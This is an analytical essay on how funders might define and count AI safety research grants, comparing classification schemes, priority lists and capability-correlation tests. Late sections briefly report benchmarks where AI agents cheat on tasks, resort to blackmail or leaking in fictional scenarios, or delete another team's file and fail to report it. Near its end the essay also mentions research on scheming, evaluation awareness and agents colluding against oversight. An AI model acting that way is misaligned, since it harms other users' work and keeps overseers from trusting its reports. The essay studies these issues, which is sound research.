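Whether to count this research should depend on whether its findings could reasonably change decisions, not whether they already have. Seventeen years passed between the 1991 workshop on genetic discrimination and the law against it, so a funder looking for results after five years would have dismissed the research. Dolan and colleagues think requiring programs on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) to demonstrate a direct impact on policy would be a mistake. The same test should apply to technical grants, since a proof about tiny changes to images may never affect a developer's decision either.

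### Reporting ELSI research separately

Funders could avoid part of the dispute by reporting research on ethics, law and society separately. The US government similarly reported research on the environmental, health and safety risks of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of a billionth of a meter. For 2006, agencies reported $37.7 million of this research, or 3% of all nanotechnology research funding.

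Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), then checked the 119 projects. *Nanotechnology* (GAO, 2008) found that 22 of them, which received about 20% of the money (roughly $7.5 million), weren't mainly about those risks. Many of the 22 explored how nanotechnology could clean up pollution or detect hazards. GAO blamed reporting categories that didn't suit such projects and a lack of guidance for the agencies. Reported spending had reached $90 million by 2010, but GAO (2012) still found the purpose unclear for 18% of the projects it reviewed.

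It would be easy to make the same mistake with ReDDDoT's awards. Rice University's project uses AI to help people cope with natural disasters, which isn't the same as reducing risks from AI. A separate line would therefore need written rules for what to include and a list of the projects counted. It should also give a subtotal for projects that could change decisions about severe risks, so that someone using the narrow definition could add that figure to technical spending and leave out the rest.

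A separate line would also make ELSI research easier to cut. In 2025, NSF cancelled more than 380 grants, including some for work on bias in medical information and on helping people spot deepfakes, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. The genome program's line has lasted for more than three decades, but its minimum is set by law, and the law on the AI institutes doesn't set one.

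## Should a grant be classified by the kind of AI system it studies?

Funders that sort grants by subject, such as fairness or robustness, could also sort them by the kind of AI system studied. In the simplest version, a grant counts as AI safety research if it funds work on highly capable general-purpose systems, whatever the subject. Research on tricking a chatbot would count, but research on tricking a camera that reads stop signs wouldn't, even if both used the same mathematics.

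The Federation of American Scientists classified grants by research topic alone when it estimated NSF's spending. Its analysts read the titles and abstracts of 500 randomly chosen grants and assigned each a main research direction. Under their rules, a project that studies which features raise a resume's score in a ranking algorithm is interpretability research, whether the algorithm is a short formula or a frontier model. They estimated that 10% to 15% of the AI money from NSF's computing directorate went to trustworthy AI. They also urged NSF to consider focusing on large models such as GPT-4, but readers can't tell from the estimate whether NSF has done so, because the categories don't record the kind of system studied.

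An outsider can usually tell from an abstract which system a project studies, but not what its researchers worry about. Classifying grants by the system studied partly answers Harding and Kirk-Giannini's objection that a narrow definition sorts researchers by their beliefs, because any team that experiments on a frontier model would qualify, whatever its members believe.

### Sorting 69,290 papers

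The best evidence about how such a rule works comes from research papers. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Their purpose was to show that AI safety research neglects harm to Black people, but anyone who needs to sort research can learn from their method. A language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

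- AI ethics, which covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
- AI safety, which covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.
- Reliability and explainability, which covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models.
- General machine learning, which covers everything else.

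Silva and Oduro also wrote rules for borderline cases:

| Subject | Safety | Another class |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to attacks | Language models and agents | Narrow vision models (reliability) |
| Privacy | Attacks that extract data from large language models | Privacy-preserving learning (ethics) |
| Interpretability | General insight into how models represent or reason, even from toy models | Explanations for people affected by a decision (ethics) |
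| Social bias in language models | Papers that treat it mainly as a frontier safety problem, for example through red-teaming | All other papers (ethics) |

Only the robustness rule depends on the object of study alone. A study of a tiny network can qualify under the interpretability rule, while a study of bias in a frontier model usually can't qualify under any rule. Silva and Oduro therefore tested a mixture of object and purpose rather than the simple proposal to classify grants by object.

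The initial sorting put 3,172 papers in safety and 5,202 in ethics. A closer check with a longer prompt kept only those in which safety or ethics was at least as important as the paper's other goals, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

To test the labels, Silva and Oduro repeated both steps on samples of papers with a language model from a different family. The two models chose the same class for 95% of papers, after weighting the sample to match the whole collection. But two sorters will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one answer is much more common than the others. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

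κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect. Kappa for the four classes was 0.85, which is very good. The models also agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was important enough in a paper to keep it, but kappa was only 0.46. Most papers passed this check, so the models would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, and (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) is about 0.46.

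The weak result may not be quite as bad as it looks, since a statistic less affected by lopsided answers was 0.79. One of the two researchers also reviewed 34 disagreements about whether to keep a paper and sided with the original model in 29. For the initial sorting, the same researcher sided with the original model in only 12 of 30 disagreements. The model should have dropped the other 18 papers, though Silva and Oduro had told it to keep doubtful ones.

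These figures measure how consistently two models follow the same instructions, and the models could agree perfectly on a bad rule. Still, the figures suggest that it is easier to identify what kind of research a project is than to judge how much it is really about safety. Judging that will probably be even harder for grants, because applicants have a reason to stress whatever the funder cares about.

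### The same papers under a broader definition

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had already labeled many of the same papers to study how rarely safety and ethics researchers collaborate. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove papers that weren't mainly about either field. Their prompt describes AI safety as research on "advanced AI systems", but it also lists robustness and interpretability without limiting them to such systems. Their safety search terms include general words such as "testing" and "validation".

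Silva and Oduro found 1,882 papers in their own collection that Roytburg and Miller had called safety. Their initial sorting had classified these papers as follows:

| Class under the narrower scheme | Share | Papers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Reliability and explainability | 31.0% | 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
| AI ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

The two schemes agreed much more often on ethics than on safety. Of the 2,091 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, 81.1% were also ethics under the narrower scheme. The 27.3% for safety is probably too high, because it comes from the initial sorting, and the closer check removed almost a third of all the papers that the initial sorting had put in safety.

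The kind of system studied explains only part of the difference. It matters most for the 31.0% of papers in reliability and explainability, a class meant for narrow or deployed models. The 32.1% in general machine learning are a different problem because, according to Silva and Oduro, they use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. A funder that searched its grants for safety terms could make similar mistakes, even if a language model checked the results.

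The comparison shows that changing the definition can remove almost three quarters of the papers counted as safety research, but it doesn't show what share of grant money would remain. A paper count gives every paper equal weight, though one grant may pay for 20 papers and another for a single expensive experiment. The collection also leaves out journals, workshops and industry reports, and its papers come from all over the world, so they may not resemble what any one government funds. The comparison also can't show which definition is better, because each pair of researchers chose its own.

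Sorting papers largely by the kind of system they study also doesn't produce a class of papers about catastrophes. Interpretability, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and alignment training account for 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The other papers may well help prevent catastrophes, but the total of 2,182 would badly mislead someone who wants to know how much research directly studies loss of control.

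Classifying work by the kind of system it studies also makes trends hard to interpret. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Part of this growth probably came from researchers who used to attack image classifiers and now attack language models. Their papers now count as safety rather than reliability, although their question is much the same. A spending total based on this classification would rise as researchers switched to language models, even if governments cared no more about safety than before.

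### Toy models, theory and a biased recruiter

A researcher might train a tiny network to add two-digit numbers and then work out every step of its calculation. The project fails the simple test because it involves no highly capable system. But the researcher can check the explanation completely, which nobody can do with a frontier model, and may learn how to tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one. Silva and Oduro's exception for toy models is therefore sensible. Anyone can promise "general insight", though, so applicants should have to explain why the method would also work on larger models.

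A strict rule would also penalize university researchers for lacking access to the best models. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform on which researchers can examine the internal computations of large language models. NSF called this "a capability currently unavailable in academia". Someone who studies a smaller model because no company will let them examine a larger one may still be working on the right problem. A fairer test would be whether a project uses the most capable systems its researchers could reasonably get when it began. That would also keep a 2019 project on GPT-2, then a leading language model, in the total as models improved.

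The platform is difficult to classify because its contribution to safety depends on how people use it. Classifying it by the kind of AI system it studies would count the whole $9 million as safety research. Once usage records are available, a more careful funder could count the funding in proportion to the computing time used by qualifying projects.

Some theoretical research doesn't study a particular system. For example, a proof about when a rational agent would resist being switched off applies to any agent that meets the proof's assumptions. Silva and Oduro include 37 papers on agent foundations, the theory of how such agents reason and act, in their safety class. For work like this, a panel can ask whether a highly capable AI system could plausibly meet the assumptions.

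NSF's $760,000 *MFAI* award for the logic and theory of neural language models is closer to the border of AI safety research. It funds work on which tasks language models can solve at every scale and which they can solve only at small scales. A proof that models can't reliably do some kind of monitoring would be useful safety research if developers were planning to rely on models for it. A proof about which puzzles models can solve would contribute to computer science, but there would be little reason to count it as safety research.

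In other cases the simple rule is too broad. Suppose a company uses a frontier model to screen job applicants, and auditors send it 1,000 pairs of resumes, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. If the model picks the man's resume in 600 pairs, the company has a serious discrimination problem. The simple rule would count the audit as safety research because it studies a frontier model. Silva and Oduro would normally classify it as ethics, and Roytburg and Miller gave research on gender bias in hiring algorithms as their example of an ethics paper.

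Someone with a narrow definition should agree with them, because using a more capable model doesn't turn unfair hiring into a catastrophe. But if the auditors also ask the model for its reasons and develop a way to detect when it is hiding the influence of gender, that part of the project would count as safety research, because the same method might reveal other hidden motives.

The kind of AI system a project studies is therefore not enough to classify it. A panel also has to ask which failure the project would help prevent and whether that failure could be severe. The answers depend partly on researchers' stated aims, which the simple rule was supposed to avoid relying on. Panels can reduce that reliance by judging the failure from what the experiment measures and giving little weight to the opening paragraph about why AI matters.

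### Why program names don't help

Schmidt Sciences has used both "AI safety" and "trustworthy AI" for much the same research. In February 2025 it announced 27 projects on testing and evaluating large language models, under a $10 million program called AI Safety Science (Schmidt Sciences, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). It now has a program called Science of Trustworthy AI, whose page lists what appear to be the same 27 projects under the heading "Understanding Safety in AI Systems", along with newer projects on models that reason before they answer.

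Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) calls for research on forecasting misalignment, on tests that remain informative when a model detects that it is being tested, on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors at a task, and on when AI agents might collude to defeat oversight. The change of name therefore didn't bring a move toward fairness or privacy. The 2026 call for proposals offered up to $5 million per project. Someone with a narrow definition of AI safety would miss nearly all of this work by excluding everything called "trustworthy AI". The program's projects still need to be classified individually, because one is called simply "Formal Verification of Software" and may not study AI at all.

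NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program is an example of the opposite mistake. Counting by name would include all of its first 11 projects, although only two are clearly about generative models. Among the others, a team at Princeton is developing a supervisor that monitors self-driving cars and home robots and steps in when necessary, and researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley are stress-testing power systems that use machine learning.

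The wording of an abstract can mislead in the same way. Under one recent NSF award, researchers plan to develop new "machine learning methodologies for AI safety" and test them in simulations of addiction recovery and mental health support. The work could protect vulnerable patients, but neither the phrase nor the simulations connect it to catastrophic risk.

### Six awards sorted three ways

Six NSF awards show how much the choice of rule matters. One gives Ziyu Yao $674,100 over five years to study the internal mechanisms of large language models, according to George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026). Another provides up to $100,000 for shared tools to evaluate the safety of language models, including a library of attacks and defenses. Northeastern University's *Protecting Autonomous Systems From Adversarial Attacks* describes a $500,000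 grant to protect machines such as self-driving cars and drones.

The fourth award, described by Amazon Science, comes from NSF's joint program with Amazon. Its researchers are looking for ways to rid face recognition systems of information that leads to discrimination while keeping the systems useful. The remaining two come from CAREER, NSF's program for early-career researchers, which also funds Yao. The award for efficient language modeling provides $600,000 to make language models cheaper to run and more widely available. The award for research on learning and forgetting provides $487,997 to study how language models pick up patterns from their training data, and why they retain private, outdated or incorrect content.

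| Award | By topic | By object of study | By topic, object and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal mechanisms of language models | Yes (interpretability) | Yes | Yes (undetected dangerous behavior) |
| Tools for evaluating language model safety | Yes (robustness) | Yes | Yes (misuse) |
| Attacks on self-driving cars and drones | Yes (robustness) | No | No |
| Fair face recognition | Yes (fairness) | No | No |
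| Efficient language models | No | Yes | No |
| Learning and forgetting in language models | Yes (robustness and privacy) | Yes | No (mostly everyday errors) |

Five awards count as AI safety research when judged by topic, four when judged by object of study, and two when judged by all three questions together. The award for efficient language models is the best argument against using the object of study alone. It funds work to make language models cheaper to run, and if that were AI safety research, much of AI companies' everyday work would be too.

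Of the two awards that pass the combined test, the evaluation project is the clearer case. It names misuse as its concern and includes a public challenge to test the tools. Yao's project aims to make language models "more transparent and useful", which doesn't identify a particular danger. It belongs in the total because mechanistic interpretability can help people oversee frontier models. A panel that required applicants to name a severe failure would probably reject it, along with much of the best interpretability research.

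The award for research on forgetting could also be reclassified. A reliable way to tell whether a model still retains private content could also be used to check whether a developer had removed knowledge about biological weapons. An abstract rarely gives enough information to decide how to classify such an award. The Federation of American Scientists warned that its sorting might have missed aims that appear only in the full applications to NSF, which outside analysts don't have.

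## Do published lists of research priorities settle what to count?

Sorting grants by the failure they would help prevent takes a lot of judgment. A panel could avoid much of it by adopting a list of research priorities that experts have already agreed on and counting every grant that fits one of its headings. The panel's members would not need a view about what AI safety means. For example, if the list had an entry on evaluation awareness, they would count a study of how language models behave when they detect signs of being tested.

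### Who wrote the lists

The closest thing to an international agreement is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). A planning committee compiled a draft from existing research agendas, and more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in April 2025. After a second meeting in May 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated it in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The update covers four kinds of research: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse.

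Both editions build on the International AI Safety Report, which 29 governments support. Like that report, they focus on general-purpose AI. They also leave out policy research, and the 2026 edition explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) comes from a single team that works on preventing catastrophes caused by future AI systems. The team's members each described open problems they thought were important. Their topics include monitoring models that might misbehave, supervising models on tasks that people can't judge reliably, and defending models against attack. Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu" and says it isn't comprehensive.

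Open Philanthropy, a funder, wrote the next list to attract applicants. Its 2025 *Request for Proposals* offered about $40 million for research in 21 areas, mostly related to the danger that AI systems will pursue goals nobody gave them. It starred its favorite areas and marked three that it advised applicants to avoid if they could. It also acknowledged a bias toward areas its grant evaluators knew.

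O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, ranked research areas instead of only listing them. In a project for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, they divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Fifty-three did so. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated an area's importance by whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. They rated its tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The ranking multiplies the two averages:

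promise = average importance × average tractability

Of the 76 areas that had enough ratings, forecasting which new capabilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 5 × 4.25 = 21.25. Explainability ranked 40th, with a score of 4 × 3.43 = 13.7. Defenses against jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards, ranked 51st.

### What the lists include

In this table, "advanced only" means that a list includes the research for general-purpose systems but not for narrow ones:

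| Type of research | Singapore (2026) | Anthropic (2025) | Open Philanthropy (2025) | IAPS survey (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No heading | Absent | Absent | Listed but unranked |
| Privacy | Advanced only (secure testing and verification) | Absent | Absent | Listed but unranked, except confidential computing (23rd) |
| Explainability | Advanced only (model internals) | Advanced only | Advanced only, plus toy models | Included (40th) |
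| Robustness | Advanced only | Advanced only | Advanced only | Ranked for language models, unranked for vision systems |
| Assurance | Advanced only (including safety cases) | Advanced only | Advanced only | Formal verification ranked (54th), robot safety unranked |
| Ethics, law and society | Studies of AI's impact, but no policy research | Absent | Absent | Ethics and accountability listed but unranked |

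The lists agree most on research into testing, understanding and overseeing language models. A grant for any of these would count as AI safety research whichever list a panel chose. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists aren't independent. Song and colleagues used Anthropic's recommendations as a source, and both they and the IAPS team drew on a 2024 review of language model safety by Anwar and colleagues.

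Absence from a list is even harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy's list has no heading for governance because the funder had a separate call for proposals on it. Bengio and colleagues excluded policy research from their list but wrote that technical solutions would be "far from sufficient" unless matched by robust policies. A panel that rejected a study of AI liability law because it wasn't on these lists would be mistaking a division of labor for a judgment that the topic is unimportant.

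The IAPS survey could mislead a panel in the same way. It left 29 areas unranked, including all 24 in the categories of fairness, privacy, ethics, accountability and the safety of systems other than language models. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise, and too few chose these five for any area to get the three ratings it needed. The lack of a ranking therefore doesn't mean that experts rated these areas as unimportant. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that privacy and fairness may be underrepresented because the sample included many machine learning academics.

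### Why the lists differ

The lists differ on "nudification" software, which turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a priority and call for ways to remove this ability from models, so a grant for that work would count under the 2026 Singapore list. The same grant wouldn't fit the aims of Anthropic's list or Open Philanthropy's, although both include research on making models unlearn dangerous knowledge.

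The lists differ because of who wrote them and why. The Singapore process included officials and safety institutes, who have to deal with abuse that is already happening. Anthropic's team was concerned with mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control, and Open Philanthropy mainly with misaligned AI. The Singapore list restricts the kind of system but sets no minimum severity of harm, so it matches neither the broad definition, which would include a biased lending model, nor the narrow one, which would exclude most nudification research.

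Even a single company can produce very different lists. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed "economic diffusion" among the focus areas for the Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on the world. A study of how AI spreads through the economy would fit that agenda but not the one that Anthropic's alignment researchers wrote a year earlier.

Specialists also notice different gaps. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the AI security company Irregular, lists wider use of confidential computing, the technology behind secure enclaves, among its top priorities. Respondents to the IAPS survey agreed that it was important, rating it 4.57 out of 5, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Open Philanthropy's list doesn't mention confidential computing.

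### Trying a list on real grants

The 2026 Singapore list works reasonably well for most of the six NSF awards in the previous section. It includes the work on language models' internal mechanisms and on tools for evaluating their safety, and it excludes the work on self-driving cars, fair face recognition and cheaper language models. A panel would make the same decisions by asking about the topic, the system and the failure.

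By contrast, the sixth award, on how language models learn and forget, would count under the Singapore list, even though it mostly concerns everyday errors. The award is partly about why models retain incorrect content, and the list's section on truthfulness calls for ways to reduce false statements.

Other headings are broader still. One covers field tests of AI's effects on subjects including inequality, privacy and education. The resume audit of a frontier model would fit there, so fairness research can qualify without a heading of its own. TRAILS's drone project is another difficult case, and two careful people applying the same list could disagree about it. The project uses general-purpose vision-language models and could fit under "Developing Trustworthy, Secure and Reliable Systems". But a panel could also exclude it because a drone that navigates a city has a narrow task, much like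 a self-driving car.

Lists also go out of date quickly. The 2025 Singapore list has entries for explainability, in the sense of feature attribution, and for corrigibility, which means that a system lets authorized people change its goals or shut it down. The 2026 list has neither and gives no reason for dropping them. A theoretical project on corrigibility could therefore have counted as safety research when it won its grant and stopped counting a year later, even though the research hadn't changed.

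The survey's rankings are fragile for a different reason. Only seven people rated explainability. If an eighth had given it 5 for both importance and tractability, its averages would have risen to 4.125 and 3.625, and its score to 14.95, moving it from 40th to joint 29th. A panel that counted only the top 30 areas would then have included explainability instead of excluding it.

### The circularity objection

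The Singapore list shows what a large group of experts would prioritize within its scope, but it can't show that the scope is right. The list excludes narrow systems by design, so if a piece of biased hiring software is a narrow system, it would be circular to cite the list as evidence that research on it isn't AI safety research. Song and colleagues explained how they used their terms and made "no claims whatsoever" that their definitions were better than the alternatives.

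An earlier list shows how little readers may learn about a list's purpose from its headings. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) followed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the paper that both sides cite in the dispute over definitions. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2021 list, later explained in a forum post that most of its academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post presents many of the same research areas as ways to reduce that risk. People with broad and narrow definitions could both have adopted the 2021 headings, each believing that the list supported their view.

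Even the label "AI safety" can depend on the audience. The IAPS team invited people to a survey on "assurance and reliability" and published a report on "reliability and security". *Expert Survey*, the version for a machine learning conference, uses "safety and security". All three names refer to the same 105 areas, so a panel that adopted only lists with "safety" in the title might accept or reject this one depending on which version it found.

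The survey still came closest to avoiding this circularity, because it included fairness, privacy and ethics and asked the same question about severe harm for every area. With enough answers, it could have provided evidence about whether experts expect fairness research to prevent disasters. A better survey would ask each person to rate some randomly chosen areas outside their specialty as well as their own. Otherwise, most ratings of each area, including fairness, would come from people who had chosen to work on it.

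A further problem would arise if the government used one list both to choose grants and to measure its safety spending. IAPS cited its survey when it advised the US government on the 2025 national plan for AI research. Such a survey is a sensible aid for choosing grants, but nearly every grant chosen this way would then automatically count as safety spending. The total would show that officials had followed the list, even if the list covered the wrong risks.

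### Why a list may still be better than private judgment

Supporters of lists can reply that a panel without one also has a definition of AI safety, but an unwritten one. An outsider who thinks the panel is ignoring privacy can't point to the rule that excludes it. With a published list, critics can object to a particular entry, propose another, and recalculate the total. Clear entries would also give agencies the kind of guidance they lacked when they misclassified nanotechnology grants.

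This is a good reply to the complaint that lists reflect their authors' opinions, since private judgment also reflects opinion, but it doesn't make an existing list suitable for counting. Open Philanthropy wanted good applications and expected to fund some research outside its 21 areas. The Singapore process was meant to guide future research, and its participants didn't all agree on how to rank the priorities.

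A panel can get most of a list's benefit by using it to include grants but not to exclude them. A grant that clearly fits a specific entry, such as evaluation awareness, could count without further discussion. If a grant fits only a broad heading, such as field tests, or no heading, the panel should ask which severe failure the work would help prevent. It should publish those answers with the list.

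The panel should also use the same edition for every year it compares. If it switched from the 2025 Singapore list to the 2026 one halfway through, the total could gain grants on nudification and lose grants on corrigibility. Spending on AI safety would appear to change even if the government had funded the same projects in both years.

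## Should research that also makes AI more capable be discounted?

A panel that used the 2026 Singapore list would count a grant to reduce the number of false statements AI systems make. But language models have tended to become more truthful as they became more capable. If next year's models would have made fewer false statements anyway, the grant added little safety. It may also have sped up capability progress, and a more capable system can do more harm if someone misuses it or loses control of it. A panel that accepts this argument would discount the grant, counting only part or none of it toward total AI safety research.

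Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika raised the problem of capability side effects in 2022. They wanted researchers to aim for systems safer than the default course of development would produce. Both also co-wrote *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a way to measure the problem. According to that paper, the 2022 work offered a philosophical discussion and only a narrow empirical analysis. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the word differently.

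### How the test works

If more capable models reliably score better on a safety benchmark, the benchmark may be measuring little besides capability. To check this, Ren and colleagues gave each model a single capability score based on 12 benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

Here is a smaller version with four invented models:

| Model | Math | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks resisted |
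|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43 | 46 | −2.0 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 49 | 58 | −0.3 | 45 | 90 |
| C | 51 | 62 | 0.3 | 40 | 60 |
| D | 57 | 74 | 2.0 | 70 | 80 |

The math scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the knowledge scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. Model D is therefore 1.4 standard deviations above average on both. Principal component analysis then finds the weights that spread the models out as much as possible when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. These two benchmarks space the models identically, so each gets a weight of 1/√2, or about 0.71. D's capability score is 0.71 × 1.4 + 0.71 × 1.4, or about 2.0.

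The last step compares the models' capability ranks with their safety ranks, using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, only B and C swap places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. On jailbreaks, Σd² is 10 and ρ is 0. Of the two, only the truthfulness benchmark looks a lot like another capability benchmark. But four models are far too few for a real test, because randomly shuffled truthfulness scores would give a correlation of 0.8 or higher one time in six.

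### Results for 26 chat models

Ren and colleagues applied the test to 26 chat models, and the main component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' capability scores. Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, so 0.8 becomes 80%, and they treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university admission tests, correlate at 81.5%.

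They oriented every benchmark so that a higher score is safer. A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse:

| Property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% (MT-Bench), 62.1% (Chatbot Arena) |
| Truthfulness | 81.2% (TruthfulQA) |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% (ETHICS) |
| Answering hard questions used in oversight experiments | 77.7% (GPQA), 88.8% (QuALITY) |
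| Robustness to fixed sets of misleading text | 81.5% (ANLI), 65.5% (AdvGLUE), 45.8% (AdvGLUE++) |
| Lack of bias | 33.2% (Discrim-Eval), 28.5% (CrowS-Pairs), −37.3% (BBQ, ambiguous questions) |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −28.4% to −42.8% (three kinds of attack) |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% (WMDP) |

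Around half of the tested safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The contrast was even sharper among robustness tests for image models, where the correlation with capability was 97.9% for a fixed collection of difficult photographs but −41.8% for pixel changes that an attacker computes against the model.

The models are old. Mixtral 8x22B, which had the highest capability score, came out in early 2024. The sample included only models that anyone could download, and eight of the 26 were different sizes of one model, Qwen1.5, so it was less varied than 26 unrelated models would be.

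### Fairness passes and alignment fails

If a panel discounted grants by these results, research on bias in language models would mostly keep its full value, while research on aligning models with human preferences would lose much of it. Research on scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks that people can't judge reliably, would also lose much of its value. Anthropic's alignment researchers include scalable oversight in their list of priorities, which doesn't mention fairness.

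The result is less paradoxical than it looks because the test doesn't measure how severe a failure would be. Bias may be a problem that scaling won't fix and still have little to do with catastrophe. The test could therefore supplement the question about severe failures, but it can't replace it. By both standards, research on dangerous abilities that grow as models improve, such as knowledge of biological weapons, has the strongest case for funding.

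The conclusion about alignment is also narrower than it sounds. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure which answers people like, and people like competent answers. Neither benchmark tests whether a model has a hidden objective. Ren and colleagues also left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (behavior secretly built into a model) because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. They therefore did not test much of the research that specialists now rank highly.

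Their treatment of scalable oversight is open to a stronger criticism. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, so more capable models naturally answer more of them correctly. An oversight experiment might instead test whether non-experts can judge a model's answers more accurately with help from a second model. If their accuracy rose from 60% to 75%, the result would be that increase, which the first model's GPQA score doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues respond that existing evaluations don't isolate such benefits, and that people increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of improving mathematical performance. These are good reasons to read a proposal carefully, but they don't justify discounting every grant in the area.

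Fairness research does not pass as a whole either. BBQ is a set of questions about people from different social groups. Scores have a −37.3% correlation with capability on questions where the text doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer, and a 76.8% correlation on questions where it does, because the latter test ordinary reading comprehension. BBQ's creators included the second set only for comparison, yet Google DeepMind reported scores on it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

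A grant to improve calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, could look like capabilities research or safety research depending on which measure the applicant chose. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% right, while another is 100% confident and gets 90% right. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. But the Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.10 for the second, because it also rewards accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

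### Do the results hold for newer models?

Several groups have tested parts of this on models from 2024 to 2026, but their results are much less stable than they look in a table of percentages.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests of AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. R-Judge scores correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when measured by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records. When R-Judge was scored by the share of safe records a model recognized as safe, the correlation was only 0.16, though it had been 0.85 with the first nine models.

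They saw a similar result in a test of whether models resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44. Among 19 models added later, the correlation was 0.07. A funder acting on the first figure would have treated this misbehavior as a problem that grows with capability, which the second figure does not support.

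*PropensityBench* (2025), a study of agents' inclination to act dangerously, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with scores from LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called. Ren and colleagues had classified the same leaderboard as a safety benchmark. Its use as a capability measure supports their view that preference scores mostly reflect capability, but also shows how much the test depends on how researchers classify each benchmark.

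The finding about jailbreaks may have reversed. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which covers ten frontier models in ten languages, attacks succeeded less often where a model scored higher on general knowledge in the same language (correlation −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed the average for each model and each language. Differences between models and between languages, such as how much safety training each had received, could therefore explain nearly all of the original correlation.

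*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the newer studies, tests whether safety benchmarks all measure the same thing. The study collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks and looked for underlying factors in the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. The three were how strictly a model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness (correlation 0.01), so a funder can't apply the correlation for TruthfulQA to safety research in general.

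### Who cheats less, and why?

A more recent set of scores seems to show the most advanced models behaving best. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

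| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

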